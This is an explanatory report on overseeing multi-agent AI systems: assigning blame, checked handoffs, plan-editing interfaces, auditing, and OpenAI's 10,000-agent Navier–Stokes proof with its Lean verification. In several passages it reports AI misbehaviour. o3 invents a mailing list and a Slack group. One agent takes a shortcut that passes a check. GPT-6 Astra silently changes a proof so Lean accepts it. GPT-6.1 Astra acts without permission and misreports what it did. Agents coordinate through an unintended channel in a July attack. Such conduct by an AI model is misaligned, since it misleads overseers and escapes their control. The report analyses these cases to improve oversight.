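Which agent counts as responsible depends on what people expected each agent to do. Zhang and colleagues blame the agent that made the earliest decisive mistake, while Chen and colleagues blame a later agent if its job was to catch that mistake and it didn't. Both rules help an engineer decide what to repair, but neither determines which person or body must answer for the harm.

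In the Village, o3, which OpenAI had trained, invented the list. AI Digest was best placed to act because it had chosen the agents, connected them and operated the whole system. Reid and colleagues call this arrangement, in which one organisation governs every agent, singular governance. They distinguish it from federated governance, in which several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, and from open environments, which have no central authority. In the other two settings, an organisation harmed by an agent may be unable to correct it.

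It may not be able to find that agent either. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that act for different parties and keep their own private records. Some failures in the taxonomy of Cemri and colleagues need a shared process, so they don't arise there, but others do, such as an agent never discovering what another can do. When each party holds only part of the record, finding the agent responsible may depend on whether the parties are willing to share what they hold. An organisation can at least settle responsibility for its own agents in advance by naming an owner for each.

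### Which remedies would have helped?

Structured handoffs replace free text with required fields that software can check. *Maat* (2026) proposes a system that rejects incomplete handoffs and compares names and other details from one handoff to the next. The paper claims that this design addresses several known types of failure, but not that it solves them. Comparing names might have caught the change from Braintree to Quincy. A required field for the mailing list's location might have stopped o3, but o3 might also have made up a location. According to AI Digest, it had also invented an alumni group on the messaging service Slack. A completed form can make an invented claim look more official, so the software would have to open the source and find the 93 people.

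Records of origin would have worked well against the empty file, provided the agents couldn't write the records themselves and each summary preserved them. They would have helped less with the birthplaces, where a real source was misread. Agents may also ignore the records. These agents kept searching after people had told them directly that there was no list, so software should mark a claim without a source as unconfirmed and stop agents from saving it to memory as a fact.

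A check against the original request catches agents that drift from their task. It would probably have passed the mailing list, because people organising an event for 100 guests do need one. It would also have passed "Honolulu and Quincy" if it only tested whether the answer named two birthplaces. The check is still useful at the end of a chain, where, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes, it can cover the agents' joint output.

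Such checks should examine the result itself where possible. When Naagarajan and Streif used a language model to judge whether runs had succeeded, it labeled 99% of them failures, and its confidence ratings were no better than chance at distinguishing successes from failures. Success depended on the final state of a database, and a run could end with a polite message whether or not it had succeeded.

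Mixing models from different companies is the easiest remedy to overrate. The Village already had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all of them joined the search. The other models adopted o3's invented list rather than inventing the same one independently, so this case differs from the shared errors that Kim and colleagues measured. A mixed team gives some protection if the second model works from the original sources before it sees the first one's answer, though both may still make the same mistake. Choosing carefully which model leads can also help. AI Digest found that the Claude models invented far less than o3, and suspects that the search for a venue, which o3 led with an invented budget, would have gone better under one of them.

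## Interfaces that show people the agents' plan

A person can correct a mistake most easily before the agents start work, if they can read and edit the orchestrator's plan on screen. Several research teams have built interfaces for this, and some also show what the agents do once they start. Researchers have so far learned more about which features people like than about whether those features lead to better decisions.

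### One plan, edited four ways

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AMBIPOM, a prototype in which a person and a language model edit a plan together. The model, called the planner, splits a task into steps and assigns each to one of four agents, which handle web search, maths, coding and common sense. The screen shows the plan as a graph. Each box shows a step with its agent, inputs and outputs, and each link shows which result a later step needs.

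The ways of editing differ along three dimensions:

- **Mode.** The person changes the graph directly (structural) or tells the planner in words what to change (semantic).
- **Scope.** The instruction applies to the whole plan (global) or only to selected steps (targeted).
- **Level.** The edit is a single operation, such as adding a link (low-level), or combines several, such as splitting one step into two (high-level).

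One question in the study asks for the distance between the birthplaces of two basketball players, who won the NBA's Sixth Man of the Year award in 1995 and 2023. Suppose the planner proposes four steps:

1. Search for the 1995 winner.
2. Search for the 2023 winner.
3. Search for the coordinates of both players' birthplaces.
4. Calculate the distance.

Step 3 combines several searches, so an error in it would be hard to find. A person could fix this in four ways.

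| What the person does | Type of edit | Who decides on the new steps |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes step 3, adds smaller steps and draws the links | Structural, low-level | The person |
| Selects step 3 and presses "auto-split" | Structural, high-level | The planner, for step 3 only |
| Selects step 3 and writes "look up each player separately" | Semantic, targeted | The planner, for step 3 only |
| Writes "in step 3, look up each player separately" as feedback on the whole plan | Semantic, global | The planner, which may rewrite all four steps |

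The targeted edit in the third row works like this, where P is the old plan, S the selected part and P′ the new plan:

P′ = planner(S, feedback) ⊕ (P \ S)

The planner rewrites the steps in S, and the software fits the result (⊕) back into the rest of the plan (P \ S). The planner sees only S and the inputs and outputs that connect it to the other steps. This protects the other steps from unwanted changes, but the planner may miss something the new steps need to account for.

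### Easier editing, but no better answers

Thirteen volunteers from one American industrial research laboratory, all at least daily users of language models, tried AMBIPOM. Each worked on eight questions, four with AMBIPOM and four with a simpler version that offered only global feedback and low-level edits. For each question, they started from a plan that could contain errors, and had to revise it and produce the right answer.

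| Average result | Simpler version | AMBIPOM |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Completeness of the plan (0 to 3) | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Minutes per task | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Mental effort of editing the graph (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Rounds of editing and running the plan | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Editing operations | 29.8 | 45.4 |

The researchers expected the additional tools to produce better plans, but the tools didn't. The percentages in the first row correspond to 37 and 33 correct answers out of 52. That gap could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that the tools did harm either. Because both versions displayed the same graph, the study also can't show whether people do better when they see a plan than when they don't.

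Participants' preferences poorly predicted which edits worked. Nobody chose manual editing as their favourite, though people relied on it for small repairs because they knew exactly what would happen. Some distrusted global feedback, including one who compared it to "rolling a dice" and worried that it would wreck the plan.

In a separate test without human participants, He and colleagues created 1,150 broken plans by damaging sound ones in known ways, then told the planner how to repair them. On the arithmetic problems, where they also ran the repaired plans, global feedback led to the right answer 84% of the time and targeted feedback 54.5%. Giving the planner the whole plan while it rewrote the selected part raised the rate for targeted feedback to 65.7%. For every type of repair, global feedback left at least 97% of the other steps unchanged on average.

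The worry about global feedback was therefore largely unfounded in this test, although the instructions were more precise than many people would write. The result was similar for 51 faulty plans that an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had produced by itself. When another language model wrote the feedback, global feedback repaired about 20 of these plans and targeted feedback repaired one.

The participants also became less careful during a session. They often checked intermediate results at first, but later they hurried and accepted answers that looked plausible. The researchers call this a "trust-fatigue paradox" because they found that checking declined while trust rose from 3.6 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale. But the 3.6 is a rating of whether information from language models is accurate, and the 5.5 is a rating of whether AMBIPOM's automatic splits and merges were appropriate. The decline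 in checking is more believable, since Anthropic's testers also got worse at refusing dangerous commands as a session went on.

Better planners may make this problem worse, just as reliable agents can make people complacent. Given the same 200 questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the software couldn't read. The newer GPT-5-mini produced five faulty plans, so someone reviewing its plans would be right to approve 39 out of 40.

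### A plan is different from a record of the work

Even a perfect plan only lists what the agents are supposed to do. In the basketball example, the search agent might find a different player with the same name. The graph would look the same as when the person approved it, and only a view of the search results could reveal the mistake. The graph also wouldn't show that an agent had misread Braintree as Quincy, because the error was in how the agent handled a result. Conversely, someone watching the agents' activity can see every web page they open and still not notice that the plan lacks a necessary step.

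AMBIPOM covers some of both, since each box shows a log once its step has run. Microsoft's Magentic-UI focuses more on the work in progress. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype with an orchestrator and several agents that browse the web, run code and handle files. The orchestrator first asks about anything unclear, then proposes a plan as a list of plain-language steps, which the user must accept before any step runs.

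After that, the user sees a progress bar, the agents' actions grouped by plan step, and the browser the agents are using. The user can pause the work, click in the browser and hand control back. The interface collapses the actions of each completed step to save space. This makes the current step easier to follow, but the user has to reopen an earlier step to check whether it really succeeded.

The agents can also interrupt the user. The orchestrator treats the user as a team member and can assign them a step. It is instructed to do this only for help or clarification, after other agents have failed. Mozannar and colleagues chose this rule by trying out the system, because they had no data on when an interruption is worthwhile. The rule spares the user needless questions, but an agent that mistakes a failure for success won't ask for help.

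In 2025, a team including several of the same researchers presented AGDebugger, which is closer to a tool for engineers. It works on the messages between agents rather than on an agreed plan.

| Interface | What the person sees | When the person can step in |
|---|---|---|
| AMBIPOM | The plan as a graph, with a log for each step that has run | Before the work starts and between steps |
| Magentic-UI | The plan as a list, the agents' actions and their live browser | Before the work, at any point during it, and afterwards with follow-up questions |
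| AGDebugger | Messages between agents, including the orchestrator | While debugging, by sending a new message or editing an existing one |

Microsoft tested Magentic-UI on standard benchmarks, with simulated users, in qualitative studies with real people, and in safety tests. Tests with simulated users can help show whether good, well-timed advice improves the result. They can't show whether a real person would notice when advice was needed, because people get tired and look at other windows. Qualitative studies can find confusing features, but they don't measure how many errors people catch with and without a live view.

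The live view is also least useful when someone runs several tasks at once, which Magentic-UI allows, because the user can look at only one session at a time. A marker beside each of the other sessions shows whether it needs input. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that the main limit on running more agents is people's capacity to oversee them.

### How a biology laboratory checks its agents

Passi and Singh's fieldwork shows what people look for when they know the work well. They observed biologists and computer scientists in a computational biology laboratory test whether AI agents, including Claude Code and Codex, could do ordinary research tasks. The team ran each agent under set conditions and examined its output and logs afterwards, but didn't watch the agents continuously. None of the published cases involves several agents working together.

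**Auditing afterwards** exposed an error that a check of the answer had missed. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The laboratory averages each fly's speed and then averages across the flies, but the agent used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the agent's figures fell within the permitted margin and passed the check.

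If three flies move at 4, 10 and 16 millimetres per second, their average speed is 10. An agent that copies the middle fly's speed three times also gets an average of 10. The shortcut could give a badly wrong answer for a different group of flies, and even here it hides how much the flies vary. The team found it only by working through what the agent had done, which had seemed unnecessary because the number was correct.

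**Watching in real time** has the least support of the three practices, because the case describes a check that someone could make during a run, not a person supervising a live one. An agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "swing" (in the air) or "stance" (on the ground). The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, used a simple plot of the left and right front legs. When a fly walks, one line should rise as the other falls. If that doesn't happen, a person can see that something is wrong with the data without reading a log.

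Some faults don't show in the plot. Python numbers the first frame of a video 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. If an agent moves data from one to the other without adjusting the numbering, every label ends up on the neighbouring frame and no longer matches the fly's movements. The lines in the plot still alternate, and the program runs without an error message.

**Steering** means shaping the work before it starts, and the team disagreed about how much to specify. A short prompt gave the agent the goal and the data, while a long one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. The project's supervisor worried that a long prompt could give away the solution, so that a good result would be weak evidence of the agent's ability. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the long prompt but also cost more to run, although Ryo had expected the short prompt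 to cost more.

This dilemma matters more to people who test agents than to people who supervise them. Supervisors have no reason to object if detailed instructions make the task easier, but they need time to write those instructions and the expertise to know which details matter.

Passi and Singh conclude that interfaces should present the few signs of failure a person can act on, instead of everything the system can record. Ryo's plot fits that advice well, but he could choose it because he knew how a walking fly moves. A general-purpose interface for agents isn't built with that kind of knowledge of each user's field. Passi and Singh also suggest letting users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it. This idea applies more widely, though they don't test it.

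### What builders mean by transparency

Builders of multi-agent systems disagree about what an interface should reveal. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at one large technology organisation who had each built a multi-agent tool or working prototype and used it in their job. Eight had technical roles, such as software developer or data scientist, and five had roles such as product manager or designer. Passi also co-authored the laboratory fieldwork, so the two studies don't come from entirely separate groups.

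The builders used "transparency" for several different things:

- a clear statement of what the system can and can't do
- a view of what each agent is working on and what it knows at that moment
- a log from which someone can reconstruct why an agent chose a tool or what another agent told it
- a picture of how the agents communicate
- evidence for auditors about where data came from and how the system used it
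- open code that lets others reproduce the results

Naik and colleagues group transparency needs by audience into those of developers, users and governance. These needs can conflict. A developer looking for a fault wants the full detail, which would overwhelm most users, while a summary that suits users may leave out what an auditor needs. How the interface should show communication between agents also depends on the system. One builder expected a group chat if the agents talk freely and a graph if they follow a business process. Another objected that agents talking to each other is no reason to make the interface a chat.

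The "catch-22" in the title comes from one participant. Organisations need transparency to trust a multi-agent system in the long run, but those considering one first want proof that it works. Builders therefore have little reason to invest in transparency early, and organisations demand it once they already rely on the system. Another participant similarly said that developers tend to think about transparency when something goes wrong.

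A company can add a better display to an old system later, but it can't display information that the system never stored. The company therefore has to decide what to record before the first serious failure, when the expense is hardest to justify.

The interviews are good evidence of what these builders think about, but they don't show what would help an overseer. All 13 worked for the same organisation and were early enthusiasts for the technology. The researchers asked them about displays but didn't test whether any display improved their work. Some builders valued transparency because it creates trust, but an interface can increase trust without making errors easier to find.

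### An orchestrator hidden from other agents

*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) tested the effects of hiding an orchestrator from worker agents. No human overseer took part, so the study doesn't show whether hiding an orchestrator from people is dangerous. Fukui ran groups of five AI agents 365 times, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some groups had a leader whom everyone knew about, some had a hidden orchestrator, and some had neither. The hidden orchestrator's edits reached the other agents as "Team policy has been updated".

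In one task, the agents role-played residents of a building whose management system made increasingly coercive demands. They could speak to the group or write privately. Fukui's "dissociation index" combines the share of private writing with counts of protective and sexual words. Among groups with extensive ethical instructions, those with a hidden orchestrator scored 0.98 standard deviations higher on this index than those with a visible leader (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.55).

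The largest effect was between the hidden orchestrator and its own workers, at 3.56 standard deviations. Private writing made up 44% of the orchestrator's actions and 11% of the workers'. But the orchestrator had been instructed, "Your statements are not directly visible to members." It may have made fewer public statements because of that instruction rather than a disturbed inner state. Fukui also hadn't predicted this effect in his registered plan.

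The workers' behaviour is harder to explain this way, because they didn't know about the orchestrator. They wrote privately more often than agents in leaderless groups (11% against 6%, a difference of 0.5 standard deviations). This could matter to designers of multi-agent systems if it holds for other models and ordinary work.

In the other task, the agents reviewed a software specification with three planted errors. Every group found at least one, so Fukui concludes that checks of output would miss the changes in the first task. But the scoring counted keywords, and it also registered hits in all 60 runs where the specification had no planted errors. Agents used many more of the relevant words when the errors were there, but the perfect score is still weak evidence that every group found one. In 26 pilot runs with another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the share of groups that found any error fell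 from 89% to 11% over three rounds.

Fukui's data cover only agents, so the experiment supports no conclusion about human overseers. He recommends revealing the orchestrator's reasoning to users as well as to worker agents, which may be sensible. To test this on users, he would have to give people the same faulty work with and without a view of the orchestrator, and count the faults they found.

### Do any of these displays improve decisions?

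None of these studies shows that seeing the plan or the agents' activity improves people's decisions. AMBIPOM's additional editing tools reduced mental effort, and several participants liked the automatic splits and merges best, but the answers didn't improve. Magentic-UI's live view and AGDebugger's message editor give people ways to step in that a final answer alone doesn't, so there is reason to expect them to help, though these studies don't show that they do.

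The laboratory example comes closest to showing that people made better decisions. The audit of the fruit-fly task changed the team's verdict on a run that had passed, so access to a record of the work clearly mattered. But this is only one case, and it depended partly on experts who knew the proper method and took the time to check it. Less expert users with the same record might have accepted the run because its number was correct.

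A direct test would show people work by the same agents in three forms: the answer alone, the answer with the plan, and the answer with the plan and a record of activity. The researchers would plant some faults in the plan and others in the work, then count both the faults people caught and the sound results they wrongly rejected. The study would have to be much larger than AMBIPOM's, with roughly 290 decisions per form to reliably detect a rise in correct decisions from 70% to 80%. It should also run long enough for people to get tired, because AMBIPOM's participants checked the agents' work most carefully at the start.

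## Ten thousand agents on one mathematics problem

AMBIPOM and Magentic-UI show people a plan before the agents start. In September 2026, OpenAI put about 10,000 agents to work on a famous mathematics problem, and it mentions no human-approved plan in its account of the run. Nobody could have kept up with the agents' messages, but a computer can check a finished proof step by step, regardless of who wrote it. That makes mathematics one of the best fields for judging agents by their results instead of watching them work.

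### What OpenAI claimed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians couldn't say whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the institute offers a million dollars for the answer. The official problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that the flow stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down.

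OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, claims a proof of C and D. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inward and shrinks, spinning faster and faster while its energy stays finite. The agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the model it offers to customers.

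Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits the agents' strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built singularities by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions. Their method left the force too irregular to meet the official conditions, and the AI systems appear to have fixed this problem.

### Who decided what

OpenAI began training the model on 28 August. On 1 September it heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and it launched agents on all the open ones. The model had been training for only four days, and during the run the people running the agents replaced it with a version that had trained for longer.

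OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity (internal friction). OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. A group of about 10,000 found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started.

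| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which problems to attempt, and which version each group got | OpenAI's researchers |
| How the members of a group shared out the work | Apparently the agents; OpenAI gives no details |
| When to move agents to Navier–Stokes | OpenAI's researchers |
| Which findings to pass from one group to another | The researchers, using Codex to pick out the most useful |
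| When to switch to a newer version of the model | OpenAI's researchers |
| Whether the proof was valid | A proof-checking program, after GPT-6 Astra had translated the proof for it |

People made the large decisions about goals and resources and could redirect a whole group of agents, but they had much less chance of following what happened inside a group. While solving the problem, the agents sent 2.7 million messages, an average of 8.5 a second, and produced about 130 billion tokens of text. That much text is 50 times the amount estimated earlier for the transcripts of the July attack, so one person would need about 3,250 years to read it. At the fastest rate that METR's investigators had at OpenAI, a language model could read it once in under five and a half hours, so automated monitoring of such a run is feasible if the company is willing to pay for it.

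OpenAI says it kept the same strict safeguards as in all its frontier model evaluations, including monitoring and isolation. The agents read a stored copy of the internet, which removes one reason to give them a live connection. But OpenAI doesn't say what the monitor looked for, how many alerts it raised or whether anyone would have stopped the run. Outsiders need those details to judge the claim because isolation failed in another OpenAI evaluation in July.

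### Teams without an organisation chart

A year earlier, OpenAI's developer conference included a slide of a multi-agent system with a strict architecture and a formal hierarchy, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent reasoning at OpenAI, has since explained that earlier reasoning models trained alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them tools to send messages and encourages them to reach goals together. Newer models create a structure to suit the task.

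Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, had expected people to spend years learning how to organise agents, but he explains in One Useful Thing why he changed his mind. When he asked Codex for article ideas, it started three agents by itself, and when he sketched three teams in a few sentences, it started thirteen. He sees the Navier–Stokes run as the same thing on a huge scale, with people supplying only "a few groups, one change of direction" and a way to pass on the best ideas.

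The run is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because OpenAI hasn't published how the 10,000 agents divided their work. METR could reconstruct how the agents in the July attack shared out tasks, so that attack is better evidence.

An organisation chart also helps the people outside the organisation. In the storm claims system, a handler knows in advance that one agent reads policies and another checks the weather. From this, an overseer can tell:

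- whose transcript to open when a particular part of the work goes wrong
- which tools each agent needs, and which ones to withhold
- which handoffs need a check
- when an agent is doing something outside its job

If the agents decide their own roles, an overseer has to infer all this from their messages, as METR's investigators did after the July attack, and the roles may have changed by then. Software could make agents register each task before starting it and build a chart from the entries as they work. This would add little work, but the entries would only record what the agents said they were doing.

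### How many agents does it take?

If ten agents could do nearly as well as 10,000, much of the difficulty would be avoidable. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic's system card (its published report) for Claude Opus 5.5 showed that performance rose most between one agent and ten. Teams of 100 did far better than teams of 10 or 30 when all had two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had longer, so the main advantage of larger teams was speed.

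Brown said he had no evidence that the Navier–Stokes problem needed 10,000 agents, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't tested this because such runs are expensive. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost of this run in the "millions of dollars". Brown gave less than 10% of the credit to using many agents and most of it to the model.

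A paper by researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, released on 17 September, is more favourable to teams. On certain benchmarks, teams scored higher than single agents even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources, and only a team finished one of the tasks. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress. These results contradict the view that teams only save time, but they don't show that thousands of agents can complete tasks that ten can't.

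Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, describes what additional agents contribute using a parameter from economics, λ (lambda), which measures how well a task can be split up. At λ = 1, agents don't slow one another down, so doubling their number halves the time. Below 1, each additional agent adds less than the one before. In the form economists commonly use, n agents work n^λ times as fast as one. Ord estimates λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for teams running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the table uses 0.6.

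| Agents | Speed compared with one agent | Total work compared with one agent | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 times | 2.5 times | 45 |
| 100 | 16 times | 6 times | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 63 times | 16 times | 499,500 |
| 10,000 | 251 times | 40 times | 49,995,000 |

On these figures, 1,000 agents would have taken about 350 hours to produce the proof, or about two weeks instead of less than four days, but would have done 60% less work in total. The time would be about 12 days with λ at 0.5 and 18 days with λ at 0.7. These estimates are rough because OpenAI used a stronger model and changed the number of agents during the run, and because the formula assumes that the same λ holds from one agent to 10,000.

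The number of pairs grows much faster than the speed, but it only measures how many routes a message could take. If each of the 2.7 million messages had only one recipient, at most one pair in 18 would have exchanged any. Using a smaller team isn't enough to make the work readable. If 1,000 agents had sent the same number of messages over two weeks, they would still have sent about two every second, but the overseers would have had ten more days to notice a problem and step in.

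### Checking the proof instead of the agents

OpenAI could afford to ignore most of the messages because it had its proof checked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify mathematical arguments. The check works like this:

1. Someone writes the theorem as a formal statement in Lean.
2. A person confirms that this statement, with the definitions behind it, is the problem mathematicians meant.
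3. An AI model writes a proof of the statement in Lean.
4. Lean tests every step and rejects the proof if one doesn't follow. The proof may not contain placeholders for missing steps or additional assumptions.

GPT-6 Astra needed 17 hours to produce a proof that Lean accepted. Unless Lean itself has a fault, the formal statement is true, even if the agents misled one another or found the proof by luck. The overseer therefore has to check only the statement and its definitions instead of 130 billion tokens. Quanta Magazine calls this check the crucial part that people still have to do.

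Mathematicians interviewed in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe the proof of the theorem is technically correct. Weeks after the announcement, the Clay Institute had not formally accepted it, though Mollick had the impression that the institute considered the matter settled.

However, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared parts of the 166-page paper that explains the proof with the Lean version and found that the two don't match. They illustrate how this can happen with a simple theorem, which says that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, this gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct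 factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the resulting proof, which was valid, but the argument the user had written was still wrong.

This happens because an AI model revises its Lean translation until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process tests whether the reasoning still follows the original. If the original contains a mistake, the model can get Lean to accept the translation only by departing from the original.

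In OpenAI's paper, one lemma (an intermediate result) bounds the size of one function using four additional derivatives (rates of change) of another. The closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. Another estimate differs in both its formula and its proof. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the paper needs ordinary peer review because the Lean check covers a different proof. They don't claim that the paper is wrong.

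Hansen thinks the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal and that the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. That wouldn't cast doubt on the theorem, but anyone who reads the paper to learn why the theorem holds is relying on the proof that Lean didn't check. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof.

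Lean also can't show how the agents got their result. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's models. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's staff or agents might have benefited from that work. OpenAI denies seeing any of it before its release, or accessing specific user data, but can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Someone would have to examine training data and access records to settle this. The same would be true if agents had broken into a server to find a proof, because Lean would accept a valid proof wherever it came from.

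Buckmaster and Alpöge have since claimed a stronger Navier–Stokes result, posted on 20 November, in which the fluid breaks down with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) notes that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the result's formal statement matches the real problem.

### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that, according to what OpenAI told Scientific American, nearly every one came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, one capable agent, run repeatedly, can produce more than reviewers can handle, and limiting the number of agents on a team wouldn't help them. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts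 Institute of Technology considers OpenAI's claim unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, roughly 156 had been checked by a computer and 216 had not. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts.

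Experts struggled to decide what to read. In Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut calls the roughly 40-page list of summaries overwhelming. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean verification.

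Publishing the failures would also help reviewers. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so if each family answers one problem, the company published results for about 9% of them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland wants the company to publish the unsolved ones too. Reviewers would especially benefit from knowing how often the model claimed a proof that turned out to be false, because that would indicate how much to trust the 216 unchecked results.

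Formal verification also takes expert time. When OpenAI announced a partial solution to another Millennium problem, on Yang–Mills theory in physics, five outside physicists checked that its Lean statement matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they said they were satisfied on 10 November, 15 days after the announcement. They didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Most of the 372 families probably need less effort, but someone still has to read each formal statement.

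### Why most work has no such check

A Lean proof needs an exact statement of the goal. Few people can state exactly what they want from an insurance claims system or from a request to "clean up old branches", and much of what they want is for the agent to leave certain things alone. Software tests are the closest substitute for such a statement, but they have gaps, as the Bun port showed. In medicine and materials science, as Hindustan Times points out, no software can certify an answer that nobody can explain.

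Some work also has effects before anyone can check it. A false proof does little harm before Lean rejects it, but an agent that deletes files or contacts customers has already acted by the time a reviewer sees the result. People overseeing such work still need to know what the agents are doing and why.

OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of earlier models, so someone reading it is less likely to detect what the model is doing. The alarm that OpenAI adopted after July depends on readable reasoning, so it may become less reliable as models become more capable. The Navier–Stokes model was more capable than Astra, and OpenAI didn't say in its account of the run how readable that model's reasoning was.

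Messages between agents may stay readable for longer, because other agents have to understand them. But all the agents in a group may run on the same model, and messages that are clear to them may not be clear to a person, as the July attack showed.

### Limit the number, trust the agents or govern what they share

Tom Davenport calls for outlawing large swarms of agents in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* The best argument for a limit is that an inspector could enforce it by counting agents, without understanding their reasoning. A limit might also do little harm to ordinary work, if ten agents can achieve most of what 10,000 can and only take longer. A slower team gives people more time to intervene, which matters particularly in AI research, where faster experiments can lead to a more capable next model, as Understanding AI notes.

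Deciding what counts as one swarm is difficult. A company could run a thousand teams of ten and pass findings between them, much as OpenAI did with its groups. A rule about planned teams would also have missed the agents in the July attack. A limit on all connected agents would have covered them, but only if OpenAI had known they could reach one another.

In One Useful Thing, Mollick argues for letting agents organise themselves. Companies need managers partly because employees have goals of their own, guard information and lose time to meetings. Agents have far fewer of these problems, he says, so a structure designed for people may only slow them down. People can concentrate on choosing the goal, as OpenAI's researchers did. He also thinks that making work easier to organise could create more work for people, because companies could attempt projects they can't staff today.

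But managers also answer for what their teams do, even when the teams coordinate well. Good coordination made the July attack worse. Mollick accepts that the conflict is increasingly between the swarm and the people who use it, and cites OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after it acted without permission in tests and misreported what it had done. His evidence supports letting agents decide how to divide the work, but not what they are permitted to do.

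Bariach and Law, writing in the magazine Noema in November 2026, want to govern the environment that agents share. This can work even when nobody understands the agents or knows their roles. Whoever runs a shared file or message service can decide which agents may write to it, limit how fast they write, and keep a record that the agents can't alter. The operator can also shut the service down, which may be quicker than finding and stopping every agent. OpenAI used a simple form of this approach in September, when it allowed agents to communicate only within their groups.

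Governing the environment fits the July incident better than limiting the number of agents does, because the agents met through a service that OpenAI ran. But OpenAI hadn't meant the service to let agents talk, and an operator has to look for such unintended channels before the agents find them. Governing the environment is also harder when no single organisation runs it. An insurer can decide which of its own agents may write to the claims file, but it can't control what a repair company's agents have read before they send an invoice.

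## An Australian framework for organising oversight

Reid and colleagues organise their catalogue of risks and controls around how much say an organisation has over the agents involved. An insurer, for example, can decide who reviews its own agents' work, how much each person reviews and who may stop the agents. It has less say over a repair company's agents, and almost none over agents it encounters on the open internet. The report came out on 10 August 2026 and is the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute, according to Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*.

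Reid and colleagues don't prescribe any controls, because the right choice depends on how much harm a system could do and how much each control costs. They also don't suggest staffing levels or deadlines, so the ones below come from an invented example.

### Three settings

| Setting | Example for an insurer | What the insurer can still control |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | Its own agents read policies and propose payments | Every agent's instructions, tools, permissions and records, and the power to stop them all |
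| Several organisations share rules | A repair company's agent sends quotes and invoices under a contract | Its own agents, and the terms it negotiates with the repair company |
| Nobody governs the whole | An unknown agent disputes a refused claim | Its own agents' tools and spending, whom they deal with, and when they break off contact |

An organisation can easily misjudge which setting it is in. A claims system built for human customers, which seems to belong in the first row, includes an agent the insurer doesn't govern whenever a customer lets an AI agent fill in the form. The insurer may not find out, because it can't force anyone to disclose using one, and capable agents increasingly pass the tests that websites use to keep software out. Reid and colleagues list Allianz's claims system in the second setting, among services that trusted customers or their agents use under agreed terms.

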